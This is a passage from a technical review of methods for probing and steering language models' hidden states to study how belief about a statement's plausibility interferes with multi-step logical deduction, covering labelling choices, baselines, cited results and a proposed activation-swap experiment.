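Without a generator, researchers often have to get the labels from a language model, and a single label can combine these properties. *ReProbe* (2025) prompts a model to judge whether each step is both logically correct and relevant. "Fae is feathered" would fail because it is irrelevant and "Fae is a mammal" because it doesn't follow, so a probe trained on these labels couldn't distinguish the two kinds of failure.

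An answer-level label describes the whole problem. The generator supplies two such labels, one for whether the conclusion is believable and one for whether the correct answer is yes or no. These differ when the question is negated. For example, "Fae is a vertebrate" is believable, but the correct answer to "Is it true that Fae is not a vertebrate?" is no. After the model answers, the experimenter can also record its answer and whether it was right.

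### Counting the labels in five chains

The table gives both kinds of label for the original chain from cats to mammals, vertebrates and animals, and for the four chains with one false rule each.

| Chain | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Answer-level label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | Believable | Believable | Believable | Believable |
| Dog | **Unbelievable** | Believable | Believable | Believable |
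| Insect | **Unbelievable** | **Unbelievable** | **Unbelievable** | **Unbelievable** |
| Plant | Believable | Believable | **Unbelievable** | **Unbelievable** |
| Carnivore | Believable | Believable | Believable | Believable |

Labelling by answer gives five cases, two of them unbelievable, while labelling by step gives 15, five of them unbelievable. All 15 statements are derivable because they come from gold chains.

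The dog chain has the same answer-level label as the chain with no conflict because both conclusions are believable and follow from the rules. Only the step-level label on "Fae is a dog" distinguishes the two chains.

The carnivore chain has the same labels as the chain with no conflict, even when each step is labelled. To separate the two, the experimenter must label the rule itself, and can attach that label to the hidden states at "all vertebrates are carnivores" in the prompt.

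Step-level labelling gives three times as many labels as answer-level labelling, but less than three times the evidence, because the three steps of a chain share most of their text. With 400 problems for each chain, there would be 2,000 answer-level labels and 6,000 step-level ones. If the correlation within a chain were 0.8, the usual formula for effective sample size would give 6,000 / (1 + 2 × 0.8), or about 2,300 independent labels.

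### Copying the answer's label to every step

A common shortcut is to give every step the final answer's label. In the five chains, this would mislabel three of the 15 statements. "Fae is a dog" would count as believable, while "Fae is a mammal" and "Fae is a vertebrate" in the plant chain would count as unbelievable. A probe would have to detect the coming conclusion to reproduce the plant chain's label at the first hop, since "Fae is a mammal" is believable on its own.

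Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, labelled hidden states by answer on PrOntoQA. They trained a probe to predict the problem's final truth value from the hidden state at the end of each step, and it was about 92% accurate in each of three models. The answer was therefore readable somewhere along the chain, but we can't tell where it first became readable because the accuracy is pooled across all steps. For their two other tasks they used step-level labels, such as the number of brackets still open.

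What a probe learns from copied labels has an exact description. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, studied two Qwen3 models on hard mathematics problems. Let Y be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and let h₁, …, hₜ be the hidden states up to step t. They proved that the best possible probe trained on copied labels outputs

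g(h₁, …, hₜ) = E[Y | h₁, …, hₜ]

A probe trained on hidden states labelled by answer estimates the probability that the final answer will be correct, given the hidden states so far. This probability can stay high after a bad step.

In a belief conflict, that would create a false position effect. Suppose again that 90% of failed proofs end in the believable answer and the rest end without one. After a model writes "Fae is a mammal" in an intermediate conflict, a perfect forecast is still 0.90. After it rejects the last rule in a final conflict, the forecast is 0. The probe would respond barely to the early failure but strongly to the late one, although the model rejected one false rule in each case.

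Some step-level labels have the same weakness because they depend on the final answer. Subhnil and colleagues restarted the models from many points in each incorrect solution and counted how often they still reached the right answer. They defined the failing step as the first one from which this success rate stays at or below 10%. In an intermediate conflict, "Fae is a mammal" would almost never be labelled the failing step, because most continuations from it still end in the correct answer. Labels for conflict chains should therefore be based on the logic of each statement rather than on the answers that follow it.

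### Adding statements that don't follow

A derivability probe needs examples of both derivable and underivable statements, but gold chains contain only derivable ones. The experimenter therefore has to add underivable statements, some believable and some not, so that the probe can't separate the two classes by believability alone.

Two prompts and two test statements are enough to separate the properties. In both prompts, Fae is a cat:

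| Test statement | Cats are mammals, parrots are birds | Cats are birds, parrots are mammals |
|---|---|---|
| Fae is a mammal | Derivable, believable | Underivable, believable |
| Fae is a bird | Underivable, unbelievable | Derivable, unbelievable |

The two prompts contain the same words, but each statement is derivable in only one of them. A probe that uses only the statement or its believability will score 50%.

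A probe could still identify the derivable statement by combining believability with whether the prompt contains something false, if the hidden states record the latter. The believable statement is derivable when the prompt's rules are true, and the unbelievable one is derivable when they are false. Adding a false distractor, such as "all spiders are birds", to half of the prompts in the first column makes this combined cue unreliable.

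A set of underivable statements matched to the 15 gold statements would have ten believable and five unbelievable statements, spread over the hops in the same way. The experimenter inserts each one where the gold statement would come and reads the hidden state there.

A model may assign low probability to the underivable statements, and the probe could then detect low probability instead of derivability. Statements that are derivable but come too early help separate the two. For example, "Fae is an animal" directly after "Fae is a cat" follows from the rules but is unexpected in a step-by-step chain. The experimenter can also check how well the model's probability for each statement predicts the label on its own.

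Whether the training examples include premises also affects what a probe detects. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, trained truth probes on statements with and without supporting premises. They swapped the premises for unrelated ones or for random characters, which should have had no effect. For probes trained without premises, these swaps often changed the output about as much as a relevant premise did. Training with premises reduced this effect but didn't remove it. A similar test here would replace "all spiders are birds" with "all spiders are arachnids" and check whether the probe's output for "Fae is a mammal" stays the same.

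### What each account predicts

Four accounts could explain a model's trouble with a false rule: local failure at the conflicting hop, a shortcut, recovery, and a late reversal of the answer. The insect chain (cats are insects, insects are arthropods, arthropods are invertebrates) is best for comparing them. Its false rule comes first, so the model has later steps in which to recover. Its conclusion is unbelievable, so the answer to "Is Fae an invertebrate?" depends on whether the model follows belief or the rules.

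The experimenter can track two signals. For the first, the step signal, cut the model's reasoning at some point, add a test statement, and apply the derivability probe. If d is the probe's output, then

step signal = d("Fae is an insect") − d("Fae is a mammal")

A positive value favours the rule and a negative value favours belief. The second, the answer signal, is the output of a probe trained to predict the model's final yes-or-no answer.

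| Account | Before hop 1 | At hop 1 | After hop 2 | At the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local failure | Step signal favours the rule | Step signal switches to belief | Step signal still favours belief | No |
| Shortcut | Answer signal already at "no" | Little change | Little change | No |
| Recovery | Step signal favours the rule | Step signal switches to belief | Step signal returns to the rule | Yes |
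| Late reversal | Step signal favours the rule | Step signal favours the rule | Step signal favours the rule, answer signal at "yes" | Switches to no |

Three of the four accounts end in "no", so the answer alone can't distinguish those three. The answer is even less useful in the dog chain, where only the step signal can distinguish the accounts.

The first column is hard to interpret because the model processes every rule before it starts writing. If the step signal already favours belief at that point, the model may have rejected the false rule while processing the prompt. This would be a failure at the rule, even though it would appear before the hop. Comparing the prompt with one in which the false rule is only a distractor would help to identify such failures.

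An early answer signal doesn't prove that the model took a shortcut either. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, labelled each paragraph of a model's reasoning with the correctness of the next answer the model reached. A probe predicting this label was about 65% accurate a tenth of the way to that answer, 69% halfway and 79% at the end. A model may also have worked through the rules without writing them down, which would produce an early "yes" in the insect chain.

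The experimenter should sort the chains by their written outcome before averaging the signals. If half of the models' chains follow the rule and half don't, the average step signal after hop 1 could be close to zero, which would look like indecision even if no chain had a signal near zero.

### Which token to read

A hidden state can reflect only the text up to its own token. In "Fae is a bird", the state at "a" can show what the model is about to write, and the state at the last token of "bird" can show how the model represents the finished statement. If a word such as "arthropod" is split into several tokens, the last token is the safest choice because the earlier ones could belong to another word.

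Published studies read hidden states at different tokens. Zhang and colleagues read the last token of each passage that contains an answer. Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, mainly read the middle token of each passage but also tested the first token, the last and the average. Bertolazzi and colleagues read only the last token before the model's judgment and suggest following the whole sequence in future work.

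In their study of planted errors, Jia and Mu took the hidden states of one token before the error, one at it and one after it, joined them into a single vector of 10,752 numbers and compressed that to 128. Leaving out some of the positions changed the probe's accuracy by at most 1.8 percentage points. Joining positions is reasonable for predicting an outcome, but an experiment about timing needs separate results for each position.

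The useful information may lie outside the written chain. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) uses labels from a logic solver to test whether hidden states at tokens throughout the problem encode which statements are provable. In a conflict chain, this would mean also reading the hidden states at the rules in the prompt, especially the false one.

Errors in token positions are easy to miss. In the data Subhnil and colleagues used, the token read for the final step was in an earlier step for about half of the solutions. In a three-hop chain, an error of one step could mean that a result reported for the conflicting hop is really about the hop next to it. Printing the selected token for a sample of chains would reveal such errors.

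### Supplied chains and model-written chains

The experimenter can write the chain and have the model read it, or let the model write its own. Supplying the chain lets the experimenter include equal numbers of every kind of statement and compare them at the same token. But a model that reads "Fae is a dog" might never have written that sentence, so its hidden states at that point don't show what it would have written.

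Model-written chains contain real failures, but perhaps only a few. If a model follows the false rule 90% of the time, 400 chains contain only 40 failures. Zhang and colleagues had the same problem because most of their models' answers were correct, so they weighted the two classes differently in training.

Uneven classes also make accuracy misleading. A probe that labelled all 15 statements in the five chains believable would be right 67% of the time. Jia and Mu's probe that distinguished ignored, corrected and accepted errors was 75.3% accurate, only 8.1 points better than always choosing the most common outcome. A better measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking, however uneven the classes are.

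A sensible compromise is to train the probe on supplied chains, where the labels are balanced, and then apply it to model-written ones. If the probe works only on supplied chains, it may have learned to detect the model's reaction to unexpected text.

### Labels from the logic or from the model

Bertolazzi and colleagues wanted to study the model's own judgments, so they grouped arguments by whether the model called them valid, not by whether they were valid. This is reasonable for that purpose, but it mixes belief into the labels whenever the model has a content effect.

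In their tests without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B called 100% of valid arguments with plausible conclusions valid, and 61% of those with implausible conclusions. It also called 32.5% of invalid arguments with plausible conclusions valid, and 2% of those with implausible conclusions. If the four groups were equal in size, 68% of the arguments it called valid would have plausible conclusions, compared with 33% of those it called invalid. A probe can therefore use plausibility to separate these two classes, even if the model represents validity separately. If the labels came from the logic instead of the model's answers, both figures would be 50%.

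For a conflict chain, derivability labels should therefore come from the proof checker, and believability labels from the model's answers to the belief check. The model's written output can serve as a third label. If the probe classifies "Fae is a dog" as derivable in chains where the model wrote something else, the model may have represented the correct step without using it.

Poor labels can raise a probe's accuracy as well as lower it. Jia and Mu first labelled their solutions by keyword, counting "wait" or "actually" as self-correction, but some of the errors they had planted contained such words. The probe reached 99.9% accuracy with these labels, apparently because it could detect which kind of error they had planted. With labels from an AI judge, the same probe on the same hidden states reached 75.0%.

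### Keeping related statements together

Randomly splitting individual statements into training and test sets would put closely related statements in both. This problem is worst when every step is labelled with its chain's final answer. In a 16-step chain, an 80/20 split would put about 12 of a test step's 15 neighbours in the training data, all with the same label as the test step. The probe could then predict the label by recognising the chain, without detecting anything about its logic. Ye and colleagues used chains of this length and an 80/20 split, but don't report whether they kept each chain's steps in the same set.

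*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes a safer method. Because the states in one chain are strongly correlated, the researchers divided the questions into five groups and tested each group with a probe trained on the other four. The effect of ignoring this grouping varies, and for Jia and Mu it changed accuracy by at most two points.

In belief experiments, it is better to split the training and test data by concept than by whole problem, because different problems reuse the same categories. A probe trained on "Fae is a dog", labelled unbelievable, in one problem can recognise "Max is a dog" in another. To avoid this, the training data could contain cats, dogs and mammals, and the test data oaks, ferns and trees. With 100 sets of categories, each of five rounds would train the probe on 80 sets and test it on the other 20.

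A failure on new concepts is harder to interpret because probes often transfer badly between subjects. For one of the models Zhang and colleagues tested, a probe trained on school mathematics had an AUROC of 0.82 on similar problems but only 0.56 on logic problems. A probe trained on logic reached 0.67 on the logic problems. Reporting results for both familiar and new concepts would show how much of the performance depends on the vocabulary.

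Neighbouring steps in a chain also tend to have the same label. Of the ten pairs of neighbouring statements in the five chains, eight match in believability. Predicting that each statement has the same label as the previous one would therefore be 80% accurate after the first hop.

Models may pick up a similar regularity. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) suggests that a small model develops a linear representation of truth only if the truth of neighbouring clauses is correlated. If models carry truth over from one statement to the next, "Fae is a mammal" might look unbelievable just because it follows the false statement "Fae is a dog". The experimenter can test this with a chain in which cats are felines and felines are mammals, which puts "Fae is a mammal" at the same hop but after a true statement.

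For the same reason, margins of error should come from resampling whole sets of categories. Subhnil and colleagues resampled whole problems, which is enough when the problems are unrelated.

### Baselines for the probe

The random-label check can fail to detect memorisation if every hidden state gets its own random label, because this removes the similarity between the labels of neighbouring steps and makes the random task harder to learn than the real one. Swapping labels between whole chains preserves that similarity. Jeong and colleagues also repeated their analysis at randomly chosen tokens, which tests whether the selected position matters.

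Jeong and colleagues trained probes to recognise eight kinds of reasoning operation, such as recalling a formula or making a deduction. For Qwen3-8B, the AUROC was 0.72 using only the position of the passage, 0.85 using only its words and 0.94 using hidden states. Hidden states therefore improved on the words alone by 0.09, a smaller contribution than the 0.94 would suggest without the text-only baseline.

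*Structured but Silent* (2026) makes the comparison harder by using 220 requests with misleading wording. Probes predicted all three properties of a request correctly 60% of the time, compared with 36% to 39% for text baselines. The prompts about cats and parrots also control for wording when the label is derivability, because word counts can't predict it better than chance. For believability, the word "plant" reveals the label if Fae is always a cat, so the experimenter has to vary the given fact to make the same statement sometimes true and sometimes false.

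Beating a text baseline doesn't prove that the model did the reasoning, because a more powerful text classifier might match the result. The hidden states are computed from the text, so in principle they contain no information that the text lacks.

Position can be an even stronger cue. In the solutions Subhnil and colleagues studied, half of the failing steps came at least 70% of the way through for the smaller model and 75% for the larger one. A rule that guessed the failing step from solution length alone was hard to beat. On the smaller model, a probe trained to find the step failed to outperform it in all ten runs. If the unbelievable statement is always at the last hop, a rule based on position will find it every time, so the training data needs chains of different lengths with conflicts at every possible hop.

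It also helps to decide in advance what counts as an improvement. Subhnil and colleagues required a probe to beat the best baseline by at least 0.05 in AUROC, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Their probe for final correctness missed this threshold, scoring 0.81 on both models against 0.78 and 0.77 for text features.

Statistical correction can't separate two properties that always occur together. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, trained a probe to distinguish three types of reasoning and got 100% accuracy. After they removed the information predictable from each question's source and format, accuracy fell to chance. But each type of reasoning came from a different dataset, so removing the source also removed the label. The result shows that the 100% accuracy was uninformative, but it can't show whether the model represents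 the types differently. The same problem would arise if every early conflict were about insects and every late one about plants.

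## What probes and interventions show about belief and deduction

Probes can recover both a statement's believability and its validity from a language model's hidden states. The representations of the two properties overlap, and altering the hidden states can change the model's judgment. But most of these experiments cover only the last token before the answer, so they can't show what happens at an earlier hop where a rule conflicts with belief.

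### Validity and believability have similar directions

Bertolazzi and colleagues asked ten open models whether each of 1,280 syllogisms was valid. The syllogisms cover all 64 possible pairs of premise types, 27 of which allow a valid conclusion. They use ten sets of related categories, such as labradors, dogs and canines, and half have believable conclusions. The researchers measured the content effect as

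CE = ½ [(A_VB − A_VU) + (A_IU − A_IB)]

where A is accuracy, V and I stand for valid and invalid arguments, and B and U stand for believable and unbelievable conclusions. CE is 0 if believability makes no difference and 1 if the model accepts exactly the arguments with believable conclusions. The students tested by Evans and colleagues would score ½ [(0.92 − 0.46) + (0.92 − 0.08)] = 0.65. A model that rejects every argument scores 0, whereas the simpler measure used by Poddar and colleagues would give it a large content effect.

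| | Qwen2.5-32B, direct answer | Qwen2.5-32B, chain of thought | Qwen3-14B, direct answer | Qwen3-14B, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 100.0% | 98.7% | 97.3% | 98.7% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 60.9% | 93.1% | 60.9% | 97.7% |
| Invalid, believable | 67.5% | 86.7% | 90.8% | 97.5% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 98.0% | 100.0% | 97.1% | 100.0% |
| Content effect | 0.348 | 0.095 | 0.213 | 0.017 |

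Chain of thought reduced the content effect in nine of the ten models. The exception was Qwen3-32B, where it stayed at about 0.06.

To look for a cause, Bertolazzi and colleagues took the hidden states at the last token before each judgment. At every layer they calculated

v_validity = (mean hidden state before "valid") − (mean hidden state before "invalid")

They also asked the models whether 1,056 single statements were true, and calculated v_believability from the "true" and "false" answers in the same way. Each vector is a direction in hidden-state space. Adding or subtracting the vector to push against the model's original answer had almost no effect in early layers but reversed nearly every answer in some late layers.

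In the layers where this worked, they compared the two directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The similarity was between 0.48 and 0.64 for the two models in the table. They also compared the validity direction with directions for two other properties, whether a request was harmless and whether one category included another. The similarity was 0.10 to 0.13 for one of these and slightly negative for the other.

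Each vector also affected judgments on the other task. Adding the believability vector could make a model classify an invalid argument as valid, and adding the validity vector could make it classify a false statement as true. In nine of the ten models, there was at least one layer where adding such a vector reversed more than 75% of judgments on the other task.

Part of the overlap may come from the answer words. The last token comes just before the model writes "valid" or "true", which have related meanings. The other two properties don't involve such a close pair. Having models answer with arbitrary letters, where A means "valid" in half the prompts and "invalid" in the rest, would remove this possible source of overlap.

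The labels could also create some overlap, because they came from the model's own answers, which belief had already influenced. But chain of thought makes the labels much less biased. For Qwen2.5-32B, the difference in believability between the arguments it classifies as valid and invalid would shrink from 35 percentage points to about 9. If biased labels were the main source of the overlap, chain of thought should have reduced the similarity.

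### Chain of thought reduced the bias but not the overlap

Across the ten models, the similarity between the two directions did not differ significantly between direct answers and chain of thought. In a regression on 57 combinations of model and prompt, greater similarity predicted a larger content effect, with an increase of about 0.056 for each 0.1 increase in similarity. Answering directly instead of using chain of thought predicted an increase of 0.188 in the content effect.

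A simple model can reconcile these results. Suppose that a model answers "valid" when

m + cb > 0

where m is the strength of the logical evidence for validity, b is +1 for a believable conclusion and −1 for an unbelievable one, and c is the influence of belief. For a valid argument with m = 0.5, c = 1 and an unbelievable conclusion, the total is −0.5 and the model wrongly answers "invalid". If writing out the steps raises m to 3, the total becomes 2 and the answer is correct, although the influence of belief hasn't changed.

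The hidden states of Qwen2.5-32B fit this account. With chain of thought, the states for "valid" and "invalid" formed tighter groups, farther from the boundary between them. But other explanations are possible, and the last token's hidden state doesn't reveal which written step strengthened the logical evidence.

For example, in the chain where all cats are birds, the hidden states at the last token could look the same whether the model followed the rule immediately or first wrote "Fae is a mammal" and then corrected itself.

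Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that the overlap arises because most valid arguments in ordinary text have true premises, so models are rarely trained on valid arguments with false ones. They did not test this explanation.

### Correcting the bias by changing hidden states

Bertolazzi and colleagues then tried to remove the bias. They subtracted the average hidden state in the truth task from the average in the validity task, multiplied the result by 1.5 and added it to one layer while the model judged validity. Doing this at layer 43 of Qwen2.5-32B cut the content effect from 0.348 to 0.072.

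Accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%, so the model made almost as many errors as before, but they depended much less on belief. For Qwen3-14B, the content effect fell from 0.213 to 0.043. The paper also reports that accuracy rose from 86.54% to 96.70%, but the second figure is identical to the chain-of-thought figure in its main table, so it may be a copying error.

The correction may work partly because the added vector cues the model to judge the argument, and not only because it separates validity from belief. The two tasks also have different instructions, and one presents whole arguments while the other presents single statements.

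Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, took a different approach. They subtracted the average hidden state before wrong answers from the average before correct ones, and added a multiple of this vector at the last token of the prompt:

h_new = h + αΔ

They tried values of α between −3 and 3 and reported the best one for each model. The table shows results on 2,400 syllogisms when the models answered without worked examples.

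| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Content effect before | Content effect after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.2% | 73.6% | 44.0 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.8% | 77.8% | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.0% | 83.3% | 8.5 | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.9% | 89.9% | 5.4 | 1.0 |

These content effects aren't comparable with those of Bertolazzi and colleagues. Valentino and colleagues average two differences in accuracy, one between believable and unbelievable arguments and one between valid and invalid arguments with the same believability. If the differences are absolute values, a model that calls every argument valid scores 50, and so does a model that calls every believable argument valid and every unbelievable one invalid. The score can therefore fall because the model has become less biased towards one answer, even if belief influences it as much as before.

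This may account for some of the improvement, because negative values of α generally raised accuracy on valid arguments and positive values raised it on invalid ones. For Llama 3.2 3B, no single value helped overall.

Valentino and colleagues therefore made the sign of the steering depend on the argument. Their method, K-CAST, finds the stored hidden states closest to the current one, all from arguments whose validity is known. It takes a majority vote among them to predict whether the current argument is valid, then sets the sign accordingly. This raised Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy to 92.6% and reduced its content effect to 4.0.

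The vote performs part of the deduction, since it predicts the correct answer before the model gives one. It may also rely on argument patterns shared by the stored examples and the test. Still, the result suggests that the hidden states contained information about validity that the model did not fully use.

Steering with vectors from the syllogisms had mixed effects on longer deductions. On PrOntoQA, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 53.6% for Llama 3.2 1B and from 53.6% to 56.4% for Qwen2.5 7B, but fell from 62.2% to 52.2% for Gemma 2 9B. Most of these scores are close to the 50% expected from guessing, so they are weak evidence of whether the correction works on chains.

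### Earlier probes for deduction and conflict

Before these studies of belief bias, Hou, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for traces of multi-step reasoning inside models. In *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, they tried to recover a proof from attention weights, which determine how much information one token takes from another. Their probe first identified the statements the proof needed, then each statement's level in the proof.

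One study probed LLaMA 7B, an open model from 2023, on ProofWriter problems and scored the probe from 0 (no better than on an untrained model) to 100 (perfect). With four statements in the prompt, the probe scored 45 for identifying the useful statements and 93 for placing them in the proof. With 24 statements, the scores fell to 9 and 80. The model seemed to identify the useful statements by its second layer and combine them in its middle layers.

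These proofs had a depth of at most one, which is too short for an intermediate conflict.

Hou and colleagues recognised that a model might encode a proof without using it. They tested this by removing attention heads, the separate units that calculate attention weights, but only in GPT-2 on the task of finding the k-th smallest number in a list. Removing the 10% of heads most sensitive to the size of the numbers greatly reduced accuracy. Removing 40% of the heads sensitive to a number's position in the list made little difference. This shows that GPT-2 used the size-sensitive heads to rank numbers, but not that LLaMA used the proofs found in its attention.

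In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 8B questions with passages that either supported or contradicted the answer it had memorised. A probe at the last token of the prompt distinguished the two cases with about 90% accuracy. Its accuracy was at chance in the early layers and highest at layer 14. A separate probe, trained to predict whether the model would follow the passage or its memory, did best around layer 16.

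Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model detects the conflict before it selects which source to use. The two probes peak in the order this predicts, but they peak only two layers apart, which is weak evidence that detection comes first. The same group then developed SpARE, a method that changes hidden states to steer a model towards the passage or its own memory.

These questions resemble a final conflict because the passage contradicts the answer itself. To study an intermediate conflict, an experimenter could train the same two probes at "Fae is a bird". One would detect whether the statement conflicts with the model's knowledge, and the other would predict whether the model then uses the rule about birds.

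### Reading intermediate statements across layers

*The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports a more direct search for intermediate conclusions. The researchers trained small models from scratch on symbolic problems with rules such as "if A and B, then C". The task was to determine whether a given statement was provable, answering either immediately or after writing out the steps.

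At the last layer, the model's output weights turn a hidden state into scores for "provable" and "unprovable". The researchers wanted to apply the same weights to earlier layers, whose hidden states may hold the information in a different orientation. They found the rotation R that brings the states of layer ℓ closest to those of the final layer L:

minimise ‖H_ℓ R − H_L‖

They then applied the output weights to the rotated states of every token in the problem and compared the results with a logic solver's answers for each statement. This method doesn't train a classifier on the solver's labels, so it can't learn the deduction from them, as an ordinary probe might.

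In models with more layers, the provability of intermediate statements was easier to decode with probes across the whole problem. The deeper models also answered directly almost as well as with written steps, at least for proofs of up to six hops, the longest they were trained on. This is good evidence that they worked out intermediate conclusions without writing them.

In an eight-layer model, the answer to a problem of depth d became readable at around layer d when each rule had three conditions, but by about layer log₂ d, rounded up, when each rule had only one. A six-hop chain with one-condition rules would therefore take about three layers instead of six.

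One would expect the faster pattern if the model combined rules by hypothetical syllogism, which doesn't require it to mark the intermediate statements as provable. The chains about Fae also have one condition per rule, so the model might have used the false rule even if a probe found no trace of "Fae is a bird".

These results may not apply to ordinary language models. The small models had no knowledge of the world that could conflict with the rules. They could also use the whole problem when processing each token, whereas in most language models the hidden states at a rule can't reflect a fact that appears later in the prompt.

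The same paper tested open models with about 30 billion parameters. On one set of problems, their direct answers fell to chance at depths of two or more, while Qwen3 30B stayed more than 90% accurate when it wrote out its reasoning. Studies of belief conflict in longer chains will probably need to examine hidden states during the written reasoning, at least for models of this kind.

### The answer can be readable when the written steps don't matter

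Ye and colleagues examined hidden states during written reasoning on PrOntoQA, using probes that predicted the final truth value at every step. They also found large differences in how much models depended on their written steps.

They corrupted one step, for example by changing "every wumpus is a zumpus" to "no wumpus is a zumpus", and deleted everything after it. They then measured the margin, the difference between the model's score for the correct answer and its highest score for any other answer, scaled so that models could be compared. The effect of the corruption is

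NLDD = 100 × (margin before − margin after) / |margin before|

Normalized Logit Difference Decay (NLDD) is 50 if the margin falls from 2 to 1. If the margin rises from 2 to 3, NLDD is −50, which means the corruption made the model more confident in the correct answer.

| Model | Correct answers | Probe accuracy | Average NLDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 100% | 91.7% | 84.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 91.8% | 20.6 |
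| Gemma 2 9B | 99% | 91.7% | −52.5 |

The probes performed equally well whether corrupting the steps hurt the model's performance, hardly affected it or improved it. Because the label was the final truth value, high accuracy could show only that the hidden states contained information about the answer, not that they represented the statement at each step or that the model used that statement to reach the answer.

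Ye and colleagues interpret Gemma's negative score as a sign that the model had worked out the answer before writing the steps. In some cases, there may be a simpler explanation. The correct answer to their sample problem is "false", and a corrupted step that contains "no" could push a model towards "false" just because the step is worded negatively.

Ye and colleagues also looked for the step where corruption had the most effect. On PrOntoQA, it was the last of 16 steps for Llama and DeepSeek and the eleventh for Gemma. But corrupting an early step also deleted more of the chain, so these results don't isolate the effect of position. As they acknowledge, a low score can also mean that the earlier steps were already enough to reach the answer. The names were invented, and the analysis included only problems the models had answered correctly, so the study can't show how belief affects failures.

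### Why a readable property may go unused

A hidden state contains thousands of numbers, and later parts of the model may ignore some of the patterns in them. Suppose that a probe detects believability from the position of a hidden state h along a direction u, and that later layers read h only through a matrix M. If

Mu = 0

then M(h + u) = Mh. Moving the hidden state along u changes the probe's output but nothing that the later layers calculate. Real models are more complicated than this, but the same principle applies.

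Ye and colleagues found a possible example in a bracket-matching task. A probe recovered the number of open brackets from Gemma's hidden states with 82% accuracy, yet the model solved none of the problems. Guessing among a few types of bracket should sometimes succeed, so the score of zero may be partly due to the format of the answers.

Even a successful intervention may reveal little about a model's usual reasoning, because adding a large vector can push the model into a state that would never occur in normal use. Activation patching reduces this risk by copying in a hidden state from another real run.

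*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses patching to create labels for a probe. The researchers inserted each hidden state from a written chain into a run where the model had to answer immediately, and labelled the state "recovering" if the answer became correct. On average, 17% of states in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen2.5 7B qualified. Probes predicted the label with an average AUROC of 0.84 and 0.80, respectively.

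This label describes what a hidden state can do, so it is more informative than a copy of the final answer. But like other labels based on the final answer, it could miss a mistake at an intermediate conflict.

*Layer-Order Inversion* discusses earlier work on back-patching, which copies hidden states from later layers into earlier ones and can improve answers to multi-step questions. When answers improve, the model already had useful information, but it probably appeared too late for the remaining layers to use fully.

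### Swapping hidden states at a written step

To find out whether a model uses a particular statement, an experimenter can replace that statement's hidden states with those of a different statement and check whether the answer changes as predicted. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) did this in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* with questions of two to six hops about invented names. Each model wrote out the result of every hop before answering.

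Their method works as follows:

1. Run the model on the original problem and keep the run if both the answer and the format are correct.
2. Change one fact in the prompt so that hop k leads to a different name. The original prompt already contains the facts needed to continue from that name, so the new final answer is known.
3. Run the changed problem and save the hidden states where the model writes the new name.
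4. Return to the original problem, insert the saved states where the model wrote the old name, and let it continue.
5. Count a success only if the model gives the predicted new answer.

In Qwen3-4B, swapping hidden states at layer 8 produced the predicted answer 76.9% of the time. Inserting the same states at a random position produced it only 11.3% of the time, and inserting states after the model had answered never produced it. Changing the hidden states of the original fact in the prompt worked 83% of the time, which gives a rough upper limit on the success rate. The model therefore used most of the steps it wrote.

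The smaller Qwen3-1.7B depended less on its written steps, especially in longer chains. Its success rate fell from 68.4% on two-hop problems to 29.7% on six-hop problems, while Qwen3-4B's stayed between 75% and 79%.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane compared this with editing the name in the model's written reasoning. Editing the text produced the predicted answer 88.2% of the time in Qwen3-4B. They conclude that text editing overstates how much models use their steps. But a swap at layer 8 leaves the original name in the earlier layers, where later tokens can still attend to it. Some swaps may therefore have failed because the old name was still available, even though the model was using the step.

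### A proposed swap at the conflicting hop

No published experiment appears to have made this kind of swap in a chain that conflicts with belief. The following design is a proposal.

Every prompt says that all birds are wumpuses and all mammals are yumpuses, and asks whether Fae is a wumpus or a yumpus. Fae is either a cat or a parrot, and one more rule makes that animal either a bird or a mammal. The final categories are invented, so the model can't choose between them from world knowledge alone. The experimenter then swaps the hidden states at the derived statement:

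| Given fact | Statement the model wrote | Statement swapped in | Direction of the swap | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fae is a cat | Fae is a bird | Fae is a mammal | Towards belief | Yumpus |
| Fae is a cat | Fae is a mammal | Fae is a bird | Away from belief | Wumpus |
| Fae is a parrot | Fae is a mammal | Fae is a bird | Towards belief | Wumpus |
| Fae is a parrot | Fae is a bird | Fae is a mammal | Away from belief | Yumpus |

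In every row, the swapped-in statement contradicts the rule in the prompt. Each word and each answer appears once in each direction, so a preference for a particular word or answer can't explain a difference between the directions.

If 75% of swaps succeed in both directions, belief doesn't affect how the model uses the statement. If 85% succeed towards belief and only 55% away from it, the model is more likely to use a statement that fits its beliefs. If few succeed in either direction, the model may be getting its answer from something other than the statement. The same test with invented animals would show how often swaps succeed when belief isn't a factor.

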